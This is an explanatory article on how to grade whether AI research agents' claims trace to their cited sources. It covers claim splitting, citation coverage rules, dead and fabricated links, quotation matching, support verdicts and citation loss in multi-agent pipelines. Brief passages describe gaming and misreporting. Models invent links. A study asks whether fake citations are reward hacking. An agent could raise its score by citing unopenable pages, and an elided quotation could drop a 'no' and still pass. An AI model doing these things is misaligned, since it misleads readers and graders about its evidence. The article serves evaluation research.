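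They then used reinforcement learning to train a small network that decides whether to split each claim in two, and whether to split the results again. They rewarded the network when the judge's confidence rose. For PerplexityAI claims with two or four facts, accuracy rose by an average of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. For ChatGPT claims, confidence generally rose but accuracy often fell. On ChatGPT claims with four facts, Llama 3 8B with retrieved evidence had an accuracy of 0.652 using the network's splits, compared with 0.809 to 0.887 using four fixed ways of splitting.

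Anyone tuning claim size should therefore use human verdicts instead of the judge's confidence. The judges in this experiment had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Lu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that splitting helps weak judges more than strong ones, so a current frontier model may not need claims as small as FActScore's.

### When missing context matters

A claim can look self-contained and still mislead the checker. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith's support for government regulations clashed with the host's views. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" is easy to understand, but a checker might find Smith opposing regulation of AI or healthcare and reject the claim, even though the original sentence was accurate.

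The opposite also happens. A claim that "the court" helped George W. Bush become president by halting the Florida recount doesn't name the court, but only the US Supreme Court fits. Metropolitansky and Larson conclude that missing context is a problem only if adding it would change the verdict. Their test has three steps:

1. Take a claim *C* and have a language model write *C*max, a version with as much context as possible. *C*max must imply *C*. If *C* already has all the context it could use, the test stops.
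2. Search for evidence on each version separately. Call the results *E* and *E*max.
3. Ask whether *E* supports *C* and whether *E*max supports *C*max. If *E* supports *C*, also ask whether *E* supports *C*max.

There are seven possible outcomes. The last column shows how often each occurred for Claimify's claims when the evidence came from Google.

| *E* supports *C* | *E*max supports *C*max | *E* supports *C*max | Outcome | Share |
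|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | – | Good: nothing was missing | 16.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Good: the verdicts agree | 47.6% |
| Yes | Yes | No | Bad: the verdicts agree, but the evidence for *C* doesn't fit the full claim | 7.9% |
| Yes | No | Yes | Good: the shorter claim found better evidence | 5.8% |
| Yes | No | No | Bad: only the shorter claim passes | 6.5% |
| No | Yes | – | Bad: only the fuller claim passes | 5.0% |
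| No | No | – | Good: both fail | 10.8% |

The third row is especially important for traceability. In Metropolitansky and Larson's example, a sentence describes Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. A splitter shortens it to "Miller has been described as an architect", and the search finds a John Miller who designs buildings. Both versions pass, but a reader who opened the evidence for the short one would be reading about the wrong man.

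With Google, 80.6% of Claimify's claims had a good outcome, compared with 78.2% to 78.4% for VeriScore, SAFE and DnD. With Bing, Claimify's share was 80.5%, and its lead over VeriScore was not statistically significant. The choice of method made little difference here, and about one claim in five had a bad outcome with each. Some of these bad outcomes may be due to the search or to GPT-4o's verdicts, because two searches can return different pages even when no important context is missing.

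For a traceability criterion, the test can be simpler because the citation specifies the evidence. The grader checks the claim against the cited passage twice, with and without the added context. Suppose the agent corrects its report to read "Readmissions fell 18% among patients under 65, with no significant change overall". If the splitter produces "HomeSafe patients' readmissions fell 18%", the claim fails. Adding the age limit makes the number correct, so the claim needs it. Adding the lead researcher's name wouldn't change the verdict, so the name can be left out.

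### Judging a claim together with its context

Even with the age limit restored, a grader who saw only "Readmissions fell 18% among patients under 65" might reject the claim for leaving out the overall result. The report gives that result, but the splitter put it in a separate claim. Adding it back would put two facts in one claim, and the grader would no longer know which one to judge.

*DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) addresses this by giving the judge both the short claim and its self-contained version. The judge uses the longer version to understand the short one, but gives a verdict only on the short one. In a biography of the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera, the short claim was "He began his wrestling career". The self-contained version also called him by a name that belonged to a different wrestler. FActScore's judge rejected the longer claim because of that name, while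 DnDScore accepted the short claim as true.

How the text was split and how context was supplied had a large effect on scores for the same biographies. FActScore's judge marked 33.0% of claims as supported when they were bare, such as "She wrote for the school's newspaper", and 46.0% when their context was written in. DnDScore's figures for supported claims ranged from 41.5% to 61.5%, depending on how Wanner and colleagues split the text and supplied the context. In a matched comparison of bare claims under the two methods, 17% of verdicts changed, nearly all from unsupported to supported.

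A small Llama model produced all these verdicts, so the higher scores aren't necessarily more accurate. Added context can also be wrong, as the wrestler's name shows. In Metropolitansky and Larson's test, only 89.1% of DnD's claims followed from the original text, compared with 99% of Claimify's and VeriScore's. Claimify puts inferred words in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so a grader can see what the report didn't state.

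### Which sentences a citation covers

Once the claims are ready, the grader has to match them with sources. Writers often put one reference at the end of several sentences, as in this invented paragraph, where the link to the study comes after the last full stop:

> HomeSafe assigns each patient a nurse for 30 days. The nurse telephones twice a week. Readmissions fell 18% among patients under 65 but did not change significantly overall.

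Suppose the study describes the nurses but doesn't mention how often they telephone. If each sentence counts as one claim, the score depends on the rule:

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| The citation covers only the sentence before it, and the grader ignores uncited sentences | 1 of 1 |
| The citation covers only the sentence before it, and uncited factual sentences fail | 1 of 3 |
| The citation covers all uncited sentences before it, back to the previous citation | 2 of 3 |

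If the grader ignores uncited sentences, the unsupported claim about telephone calls doesn't affect the score. If the grader fails them, it catches that claim but also rejects the first sentence, which the study supports, and encourages the agent to repeat the same link three times. Applying a citation to all the uncited sentences before it matches how many people write, and here it gives the right verdict on each sentence. This works less well in a long section with a single reference at the end, because the writer may have meant that reference for the last sentence only. A criterion could limit each citation to sentences in the same paragraph, and the agent should know this rule before it writes.

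Benchmarks also differ in how they treat claims that lack their own citation. Han and colleagues compared their benchmark, DEER, with nine others. DeepResearch Bench ignores uncited sentences, while ResearcherBench counts uncited claims as ungrounded. ReportBench looks for evidence on the web and has models vote, so it doesn't test the report's own sources. DeepScholar-Bench uses a window of neighbouring sentences, matching claims to citations by distance alone.

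Both versions of the covering rule apply a link only to the text before it, so neither covers a sentence that depends on an earlier citation. If the paragraph continued with "This improvement came mostly from fewer heart-failure cases", the relevant source would be the one already cited.

### How DEER traces uncited claims

DEER, which Han and colleagues released in December 2025, tries to use a claim's meaning to find its source. In the paper's example, a report says that multi-junction solar cells have reached efficiencies above 45% and cites a source. The next sentence, which has no citation, attributes "this dramatic increase" to layers of different semiconductor materials. Because the second sentence explains the efficiency figure in the first, DEER checks it against the same source.

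The system first numbers every paragraph and sentence. A language model, GPT-5-mini in the final version, receives the whole report but extracts claims from only 20 sentences at a time. For each claim it records the type, any citation in the sentence and, if there is none, the position of the earlier sentence that the claim depends on. The claim then inherits that sentence's citations. In symbols, if *C*(*s*) is the set of citations in sentence *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the set of earlier sentences that *s* depends on, the sources to check for *s* are

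*V*(*s*) = *C*(*s*) ∪ the union of *C*(*k*) for every *k* in *R*(*s*).

The formula only considers citations in earlier text, although the instructions to the model also accept a citation elsewhere in the same paragraph. DEER then opens the sources, picks out the most relevant passages and checks whether they support the claim. An inherited citation is only a candidate until this check. If the model has linked a claim to the wrong sentence, the source will usually not support it and the claim will fail.

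In the reports that Han and colleagues evaluated, only 62.5% of the verifiable claims had their own citation. Tracing dependencies let DEER check about 91%. Han and colleagues also compared this method with a sliding window, which collects every citation within a fixed number of sentences of the claim. They tested both on 131 uncited claims for which experts had identified the right sources. Precision is the share of collected citations that were right, and recall is the share of right citations that were collected.

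| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing dependencies | 71% | 74% |
| Window of 5 | 68% | 80% |
| Window of 10 | 62% | 88% |
| Window of 15 | 56% | 93% |

Han and colleagues prefer tracing because it brings in fewer irrelevant sources. But they also argue that irrelevant sources do little harm, since the support check will reject them. If that is right, recall matters more than precision, because a claim will fail if the method misses its source, however good that source is. A window of 10 or 15 sentences would then be safer for a grader who can open more pages and doesn't mind crediting a source that the writer cited for something else.

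In the chosen set-up, the model found 91% of the claims that experts had extracted, and its F1 score for separating checkable claims from the rest was 79 out of 100. The expert labels came from only two reports with 728 claims. The comparison with windows used only claims that the model had already classified correctly. The 91% leaves out factual claims with no source anywhere in the report, like the one about solar panels and hurricanes. A separate DEER measure, evidence coverage, partly makes up for this by reporting the share of all claims that can be traced to a source.

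The full benchmark has 50 report-writing tasks in 13 fields. Besides tracing claims, it has an LLM judge score each report on 101 quality items, using notes that experts wrote for each task. These notes raised the average correlation between five judges and human experts from 0.64 to 0.73.

Web search made the biggest difference to how well reports used their sources. On "information integrity", a scale from 0 to 10, models without search scored between 1.07 and 2.33, while deep research agents and models with search scored between 5.10 and 6.97. OpenAI's deep research agent scored highest, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with search. The scale covers whether the sources supported the claims, whether their pages could be opened, how reliable they were and how evenly the report spread its citations among them, so a 6.97 doesn't mean that the sources supported 70% of the claims.

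## Checking the quotation and judging whether it supports the claim

With claims and sources matched, the grader can start opening the sources. Suppose the HomeSafe report claims that "HomeSafe cut readmissions by 18%" and gives a link to the study, along with the quotation "Readmissions fell 18% among patients under 65". The grader asks four questions in order:

1. Does the link open?
2. Do the quoted words appear in the document?
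3. Is the document about the subject of the claim?
4. Does the evidence support every part of the claim?

Ordinary software can answer the first two questions, but the other two need judgement from a person or an LLM judge. The HomeSafe claim passes the first three and fails the fourth. Citations from recent models also fail mostly at the fourth. The software checks make mistakes too, many of which count against good citations.

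### Dead links, blocked pages and changed text

A web server answers each request with a status code, such as 200 for success, 404 when there is no page at the address, and 403 when the server refuses the visitor. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten models and research agents and found that 5% to 18% didn't work, depending on the system. They looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page had existed and later disappeared. If it had none, the model had probably invented the address, although the archive could have missed a real page. Dead links without a copy made up 3% to 13% of all the links tested.

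If a page has disappeared, the grader can read the archived copy closest to the date the agent used the page. About two thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent had an archived copy.

Rao and colleagues didn't count links that returned a 403 as dead, because 99.7% of those pages were live when they tried them in an automated browser. In one of their tests, 403s made up 7% to 17% of all links, depending on the model, and most came from academic publishers. A grader that failed those links would penalise the HomeSafe report for citing a journal. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) similarly treats only a 404 or a 410 (permanently removed) as a sign that a page doesn't exist.

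A page can also return a 200 when the cited content is gone. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) examined pages that AI systems had cited in 2023. Judged by status code alone, 11.8% of the addresses were dead. The figure rose to 16.0% with the addition of pages that returned a 200 but showed an error message, a substitute page or a parked domain. A judge who received one of these 200 pages would find no support for the claim and blame the agent.

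Software also can't read many pages that a person could. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a crawler retrieved 58.3% of 396,670 cited addresses. Forums and question-and-answer sites made up 16.6% of all the sources but 8.6% of those the crawler could read, so the checkable citations were not a fair sample. *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool for checking references in scientific manuscripts, fails to retrieve about 42% of the references because of paywalls or missing identifiers.

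The grader then has to decide what to do with claims it couldn't check. If 60 of a report's 100 claims pass, 20 fail, and the sources for the other 20 won't open, the report scores 60% if the grader counts those 20 as failures and 75% if it leaves them out. Counting them as failures lowers the scores of reports that cite paywalled journals, but leaving them out lets an agent raise its score by citing pages that nobody can open. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI answers to medical questions, leaves out unreadable sources, which made up 11.7% of the cited pages. *CompareDR* has a separate verdict, "insufficient material", which is more informative as long as the grader publishes the number of claims that received it.

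Recording why a check failed also helps. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a judge labelled some citations "unverifiable", and in 23.9% of these cases it mentioned in its reasoning that a site had refused access. Those verdicts reflect the judge's access to the web and are not evidence for or against the citations.

The surest way to avoid these problems is to keep the text the agent read. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) took source documents from the agents' own logs instead of downloading them again, so paywalls and later edits couldn't affect the result. Readers usually can't see those logs, so a traceability criterion must still require a public link or a saved copy in the deliverable.

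### Exact, normalised and elided quotations

Once the document is open, software can search it for the quotation. The test in *Verifiable by Construction* accepts three kinds of match:

- Exact: the quotation matches the source character for character.
- Normalised: the quotation matches after software has put both texts in lower case, made quotation marks, dashes and spaces uniform, and removed reference numbers, bullets and table markup.
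- Elided: the quotation contains an ellipsis, and the fragments around it appear in the source in the same order. The software ignores fragments shorter than ten characters, and at least two longer ones must remain.

A grader needs to tolerate small differences between a quotation and its source. Only 44.8% of the quotations from Claude Haiku 4.5 matched exactly, and the normalised rule admitted another 23.9%. Without that rule, a grader would have rejected about a third of the model's genuine quotations over details such as capitalisation. The rule hardly mattered for Claude Opus 5, since 99.5% of its quotations matched exactly.

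The rule that allows ellipses is riskier. The study's full sentence is "Readmissions fell 18% among patients under 65; there was no significant change overall." An agent could shorten it to "Readmissions fell 18% … significant change overall". This quotation passes because both fragments are long enough and appear in the right order, even though it omits the word "no". A judge that sees only the shortened version could easily accept 18% as the overall result, so a grader who allows ellipses should give the judge the whole passage the fragments come from.

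A quotation can also match the text in the file but not the original source. Before its test, *Verifiable by Construction* used GPT-4o to turn the guidelines' tables and figures into text. If GPT-4o misread a dose, a model could copy the wrong number and still pass the verbatim check. This matters in medicine, where tables often hold the numbers that a reader most needs to confirm.

### What the judge decides

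A proper support check would also reject any off-topic document, but running the topic check separately shows whether the agent picked the wrong document or misused the right one.

To judge support, the grader has to break the claim into its points and look for each in the evidence. In *Verifiable by Construction*, the LLM judge receives the user's question, the claim and the quotations attached to it, but not the rest of the source. It may use the question to work out which patient the claim is about, but not as evidence. It chooses one of four verdicts: fully supported, partially supported, not supported or contradicted. If it is uncertain between two, it has to pick the one that gives the claim less credit.

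Under these rules, the HomeSafe claim is partially supported, because the quotation confirms an 18% fall only for patients under 65. If the agent had quoted the whole sentence, the judge should probably have chosen "contradicted", since the sentence also reports no significant change overall. The agent would then have received a worse verdict for quoting more honestly, but the claim fails under both verdicts.

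Showing the judge only the quotation tests whether a reader could verify the claim from the quotation alone, but it can also make a good source look inadequate. *VeriTrail* (2025), which presents a method for tracing errors through chains of model outputs, gives the example of the sentence "He served as its CEO from 2006-2010". This sentence supports a claim about John Smith and Company X only if the surrounding text identifies them. The method therefore gives its judge the full source text or a summary that includes the context.

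Software can catch some careless verdicts. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) uses a program that accepts a judge's verdict of "supported" only if the judge has named at least one supporting passage, with a confidence of 0.6 or more, and has reported that the evidence covers the claim. Otherwise the program changes the verdict to "not enough information". A judge therefore can't pass a claim without pointing to evidence, but a judge that misreads the passage will still satisfy both rules.

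### Fourteen models and four clinical guidelines

*Verifiable by Construction* follows claims through all these stages and counts how many are left after each. The team, from Johns Hopkins University, picked 74 subsections from four American guidelines on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. For each subsection, they had GPT-4o mini write one question that asked for a fact, one that described a patient, and one that asked how to discuss the matter with a patient, which made 222 questions in total.

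A language model then chose the guideline sections relevant to each question. It did this once, so all 14 models under test worked from the same text. In about 92% of cases, that text included the subsection the question was based on. The models had to answer in two or three sentences and attach a short verbatim quotation to every clinical claim.

The main measure is the certified claim rate, the share of all claims that are certified. A claim is certified if it has at least one verbatim quotation and its verbatim quotations fully support it. A claim here is a whole sentence that contains something to check. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5 mini.

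| Stage | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 658 | 568 |
| With a verbatim quotation | 645 (98.0%) | 563 (99.1%) |
| At least partly supported | 643 (97.7%) | 562 (98.9%) |
| Fully supported (certified) | 244 (37.1%) | 445 (78.3%) |
| Certified, or recovered from text the model had read | 560 (85.1%) | 527 (92.8%) |

GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of the 14 models, at 78.3%. Opus 5 scored more than 40 points lower, even though it quoted almost perfectly and invented no quotations. Nearly all of that gap came from quotations that supported the claim only partially.

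The judge sorted claims without full support into four types. The examples are for HomeSafe, and the counts are for Opus 5.

| Type of failure | What the claim does | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | Adds a point that the quotation doesn't mention | The quotation gives the fall in readmissions, and the claim adds that 40 hospitals use HomeSafe | 347 |
| Strength inflation | Makes a statement firmer | "May consider HomeSafe" becomes "should use HomeSafe" | 40 |
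| Scope inflation | Widens the group | Patients under 65 become all patients | 9 |
| Causal upgrade | Turns an association into a cause | "Was associated with fewer readmissions" becomes "cut readmissions" | 5 |

In one unsupported addition, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation covered low-dose aspirin and preeclampsia, but not the twelfth week.

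The detail may well have been elsewhere in the guideline. To find out how often this happened, the team had a language model look for the missing evidence in the sections Opus 5 had read. It checked 345 claims with unsupported additions and found passages for 316 of them. Adding these to the 244 certified claims gives 560, or 85.1% of the total. Most of Opus 5's claims therefore seem to have had a basis in the text, even where Opus 5 failed to show it to the reader.

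The 85.1% is less certain than the 37.1% because the model that searched for the passages also decided whether they supported the whole claim. Software then confirmed that the passages were in the guideline, but no second judge assessed whether they supported the claim.

### Why Opus 5 scored so low

Opus 5 wrote long sentences, and a long sentence has more points to support. More than half of its claims had 35 words or more. Its quotations fully supported 28% of these and 59% of its claims under 25 words. GPT-5.4 did better at every length, with full support for 72% of its long claims and 81% of its short ones. If Opus 5 had written GPT-5.4's mix of long and short claims and kept its own success rate at each length, about 45% of its claims with a quotation would have been fully supported, instead of 38%. GPT-5.4 reached 77%, so length explains only a small part of the gap.

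Changing the instructions made a bigger difference. The team first asked for a "SHORT verbatim passage", then tried asking for a passage supporting "EVERY point the claim makes". Full support rose for all 14 models, by 11 points on average, and quotations became 27% longer. The certified claim rate rose from 37.1% to 54.0% for Opus 5 and from 78.3% to 88.6% for GPT-5 mini. GPT-4.1 mini got worse overall because it attached fewer usable quotations.

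Some of that improvement may be chance. When the team repeated the original test twice, Opus 5 scored 43.4% and 43.2%, so the published 37.1% was the lowest of three results. Compared with the average of all three, 41.2%, the new prompt added about 13 points instead of 17. Anyone who uses this kind of score to choose between models should run the test more than once and tell the models exactly how much a quotation has to cover.

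The judge also seems to have been slightly too strict. Two of the paper's authors labelled 70 pairs of claims and quotations without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with the judge on 91% and 89% of the pairs, and with each other on 91%. Corrected for chance, their agreement with the judge was 0.86 and 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. Neither author rated any pair more strictly than the judge did. Of the 30 pairs that the judge rated partially supported, one author rated four as fully supported and the other rated five. If the same proportion of Opus 5's 399 partially supported claims were fully supported, its certified rate would be about 45% to 47%, though this estimate is rough because the 30 pairs came from many models.

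Two other LLM judges also put GPT-5 mini far ahead of Opus 5. One of them, Grok 4.3, was stricter with both and found full support for only 30% of Opus 5's quoted claims and 66% of GPT-5 mini's. The order of the two models is more reliable than their exact scores.

GPT-4o mini wrote the questions from the guidelines, so the answers were nearly always in the text. Models could do worse on real questions, where the evidence may be missing. DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the 14 models tested, also identified the claims, judged whether the sources supported them and searched for missing passages. The team found no sign that it favoured its own answers but couldn't rule out an effect at the earlier stages. A certified claim can still be bad medical advice if the guideline is out of date.

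### Strict and lenient support

Under a lenient rule, which also counts partly supported claims, Opus 5 scores 99.7% and GPT-5 mini 99.8% on the claims that have a quotation. Under a strict rule, they score 37.8% and 79.0%. The lenient scores are so high because almost any quotation on the right subject confirms some part of a sentence. *OpenBioRQ* shows a similar gap for biomedical references, of which 37% fully supported the claim and another 47% supported part of it.

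The choice of rule can even reverse a ranking. Fan and colleagues published both the share of citations with full support, *f*, and the average score for four commercial research agents. Because partial support scores 0, the average equals *f* − *n*, where *n* is the share with no support. OpenAI's agent had an *f* of 0.71 and an average of 0.49, so *n* was 0.22, which leaves 0.07 for partial support. The same calculation for all four gives:

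| Agent | Full support (strict) | Partial support | No support | Full or partial (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 71% | 7% | 22% | 78% |
| Qwen | 69% | 17% | 14% | 86% |
| Perplexity | 56% | 30% | 14% | 86% |
| Gemini | 55% | 36% | 9% | 91% |

OpenAI's agent is the best of the four under the strict rule and the worst under the lenient one. Gemini's is the reverse, because its citations often supported only part of a claim but rarely failed to support any of it.

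The strict score is the right one for a traceability criterion, since a reader who relies on a sentence relies on all of it. Reporting the lenient score alongside it helps diagnose what went wrong. An agent with a high lenient score and a low strict score, like Opus 5, probably needs longer quotations or shorter sentences. If both scores are low, the agent is citing the wrong passages.

### Working links to relevant pages that don't support the claim

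Opus 5 was given the right guideline sections, but a research agent has to find its own sources on the web. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested this case by giving 14 models 130 research queries from two existing benchmarks. Software extracted each claim and its link from the resulting reports and opened the linked page. An LLM judge then answered yes or no to whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. There was no verbatim check because the reports contained links without quotations.

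For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 94% to 100% of links worked and 81% to 96% of citations led to relevant pages. But the pages supported the claims in only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of cases. GPT-5.4 had almost no broken links and 94% relevance, but only 48% support. A reader who clicked on a few of its links to see whether they looked right would greatly overestimate how often its sources support its claims.

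Some of the paper's results may rest on fewer than the 130 queries it states. The paper reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 produced a properly cited report for 83.3% of the queries and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 96.7%. No whole number out of 130 gives either percentage, but 25 and 29 out of 30 do.

Onweller and colleagues also gave two of the models varying limits on tool calls, such as searches and page visits. The table gives the share of citations that supported their claims.

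| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Opus 4.6, while links and relevance stayed above 92%. The paper describes this as an average drop of "approximately 42%", which is the average of 62 and 22 percentage points. Relative to the starting scores, the drops were 79% for GPT-5.4 and 28% for Opus 4.6, an average of 53%.

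The paper doesn't report how many citations each percentage is based on. The starting percentages may be based on very few, because an agent that makes two tool calls can't cite much. For example, 80.0% and 78.6% could be 4 out of 5 and 11 out of 14. But the decline doesn't depend on the starting percentages, since GPT-5.4 still lost 29 percentage points between 10 and 150 calls and Opus 4.6 lost 17.

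Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model that has read more pages is more likely to mix up which page each fact came from. Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in another benchmark, *MMDeepResearch-Bench*. They found that Gemini Deep Research had higher citation coverage than the model it runs on but more often attached facts to the wrong person, company or other entity.

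The way the test assigns and scores citations could also cause part of the decline. The test applies a citation to all the uncited sentences before it, which works less well when links are far apart. It also judges each source separately, so a sentence that makes two claims and cites one good source for each scores 0 out of 2, because neither source supports the whole sentence. An agent that reads more pages may well write more such sentences. *Verifiable by Construction* avoids this problem with quotations by judging all of a sentence's quotations together, and the same could be done with sources.

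### How much truncated text could matter

Judges often see only part of a page, because long texts cost more to process. Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, for the relevance check. They don't mention a cut for the support check, but they describe both checks as using the same stored page content. If the support judge also saw only the beginning, it would have failed a correct citation to page 30 of a report, because its instructions were to give 0 when the facts were "contradicted, absent, or uncertain".

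Such a cut would hardly affect the relevance score, since the first 800 words usually show what a page is about. The gap between the relevance and support scores is therefore a rough upper limit on how much the cut lowered the support score. That gap is 46 points for GPT-5.4 and 19 for Opus 4.5. The true loss would be smaller, because some of the unsupported claims surely had no support anywhere on the page.

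Truncating cited passages has changed a published result. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) compares two ways of answering questions about research papers. One retrieves passages from the original papers, and the other uses a wiki that a language model compiled from them. In the first version of the paper, 40.2% of the wiki's cited claims were supported, against 18.9% for the original passages. The researchers then discovered that their script had cut every cited passage to 1,500 characters before scoring. With the full text, the order reversed. Counting all claims, including uncited ones, 47.3% were supported with the original passages and 31.6% with the wiki.

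Truncation might also explain some of the drop in support as tool calls increased. A fixed cut would lower every score in the table, so it could cause a decline only if agents that search longer take more of their facts from deep inside long documents. That is plausible, because a quick search tends to turn up short summaries, while a long one leads to reports and PDFs. Relevance would then stay high while support fell, which matches the results. But GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 went through the same procedure and ended up 41 points apart, and truncation can't account for that whole gap unless they cited very different kinds of documents. The decline is probably real, but its size is uncertain until somebody rechecks the failed citations against the full pages.

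Summaries can lose evidence too. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, summarises each web page before it reaches the judge. If the summary leaves out the sentence about patients under 65, the judge cannot detect the omission.

Giving the judge more text appears to make it slightly worse at catching errors. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that the judge found 2 to 5 percentage points fewer of the errors it was supposed to catch when the correct source was hidden among 2, 5 or 10 irrelevant documents. If the agent supplies an exact quotation, the judge doesn't need to read the full document. Software can search it for the quoted words and pass the judge that passage with a few paragraphs on either side.

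### Where multi-agent systems lose citations

Many research systems divide the work among several agents. In AI-Q, an open-source system from Nvidia, a search tool returns extracts from web pages and a summary of them. Researcher agents turn these into notes with citations, and an orchestrator agent writes the final report from the notes. The orchestrator may never see the original pages, so a citation can go wrong each time one agent passes text to the next.

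Hirsch and colleagues devised a way to find out which agent made the mistake. For each sentence that an agent writes, an LLM judge looks for the passages in the agent's own input that support it. It then checks whether those passages had citations and whether the agent kept them. A sentence can fail in four ways:

- Hallucination: the input doesn't fully support the sentence.
- Uncited input reliance: the input supports the sentence, but only with the help of passages that had no citation.
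- Uncited output: the input had citations, and the agent dropped all of them.
- Insufficient citations: the sentence has citations, but they don't include all the ones it needs.

If the orchestrator's sentence passes, the judge moves back to the agent that supplied the text and repeats the test, until it finds an error or reaches an original document. Hirsch and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human verdicts on 50 sentences, and 76% matched.

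They applied the method to three open-source systems on 20 research tasks. The sources supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation in AI-Q's reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's.

Some of the mistakes are easy to recognise. One AI-Q researcher quoted a remark from Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders and linked to the letter, but the orchestrator paraphrased the remark and left out the link. In another case, a note cited a World Bank document for the average duration of certain central bank investments, and the report repeated the numbers but cited a different World Bank document. A grader who checked only that the link worked and the page was on topic would probably have accepted that citation.

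Other errors start earlier, and later agents copy them. AI-Q's search tool summarised several articles about a new office of the US Space Force and added data-sharing commitments that appeared in none of them. A researcher agent repeated the commitments with links to the real articles, and the orchestrator copied both. The final report therefore contained a false claim with several genuine links, even though these two agents had reproduced their input accurately.

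MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited a note's internal code, a string of letters and digits, instead of a web address. The note may have contained good evidence, but a reader can't open it, so the citation fails the first check.

The method traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator, and about 70% of the orchestrator's errors were citation mistakes rather than hallucinations. The researchers had a higher error rate, with mistakes in 71% of their sampled sentences compared with 31% for the orchestrator, but many of the researchers' sentences never reach the report. The method also checks the orchestrator first and stops at the first error it finds, so if the orchestrator drops a citation from a note that was already wrong, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

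Hirsch and colleagues tested two fixes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. The first added a single instruction telling the orchestrator not to use information without citations. The second replaced the researchers' notes with the original extracts from the pages they cited. Each raised the share of supported sentences from about 64.5% to just under 70% without lowering report quality. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so the true improvement could be considerably smaller or larger. With the extracts, the share of citations relevant to their sentence also rose, from 87.6% to 94.1%.

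The second repair is nearly required when a criterion demands exact quotations. An orchestrator that receives only paraphrased notes has no source text to copy, so anything it puts in quotation marks will be another agent's words.

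## What checking costs and how often graders err

Exact quotations also save the checker time, because they leave less to read. In *Attributable by Construction*, Guan (2026) timed three graduate students as they judged claims from news summaries written by three systems, with 255 claims from each. One system cited whole passages, and another cited spans of text shorter than a sentence. The third, Guan's own, splits the source documents into atomic claims, ties each one to a verbatim quotation, and writes the summary from these claims, so every citation leads back to the quoted words.

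| What the citation points to | Cited text per claim | Average time per claim | Time for 150 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | 95 tokens | 31 seconds | 78 minutes |
| Span | 34 tokens | 14 seconds | 35 minutes |
| Span anchored to a claim | 22 tokens | 9 seconds | 23 minutes |

Tokens are the word fragments that language models process, so 95 of them make up about 70 words. At the $30 an hour that Guan paid, checking 150 claims would cost about $39 with passages and $11 with anchored spans. Most of the saving comes from replacing passages with spans of any kind.

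A real check would take longer, because the students saw only the claim and the cited text, side by side, and couldn't open the source. Someone checking the HomeSafe report has to load each page and find the passage. Under the sample criterion, they also have to look for omitted results nearby, which nobody can do in nine seconds. At Guan's 31 seconds per claim, checking an average OpenAI report would take 56 minutes instead of the five hours estimated earlier. If that estimate is about right, putting the cited text next to the claim saves more time than shortening it.

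The systems also differed in citation quality. The students found full support for 89% of claims with anchored spans, 82% with ordinary spans and 68% with passages. A bad citation probably takes longer to judge, because the reader has to go through all the cited text before rejecting it, so some of the difference in checking time may come from citation quality rather than length.

### How wording affects checking time

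*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) examines how a claim's wording affects the time it takes to check. Crowd workers judged sentences from answers to 480 questions. Some answers joined exact quotations, while others paraphrased the quotations, condensed them or added new material. To allow for differences in reading speed, the team divided each worker's times by that worker's average for quoted sentences.

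Paraphrased sentences took over 40% longer to check than quoted ones, even though they were meant to contain the same information. The slowest sentences took up to three times as long. They came from answers that GPT-4 wrote without sources, and software added the citations afterwards. These answers had 3.14 citations per cited sentence, compared with 1.19 for quoted sentences, so checkers had more to read. But the number of citations can't fully explain the difference, because Google's Gemini gave only one per cited sentence and its sentences still took longer to check than those in any of the formats built from quotations.

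Workers spent more time on sentences with missing support, but Worledge and colleagues found that even among fully supported sentences, rewritten text took longer to check than quoted text. Condensed answers had far fewer words than quoted ones, but checking a whole answer took as long or longer.

A report made entirely of quotations would be quick to check but unpleasant to read, since readers found the rewritten answers more useful. Worledge and colleagues suggest quoting the most important information and paraphrasing the rest. The HomeSafe report could quote the study's readmissions result and paraphrase the description of the nurses' work.

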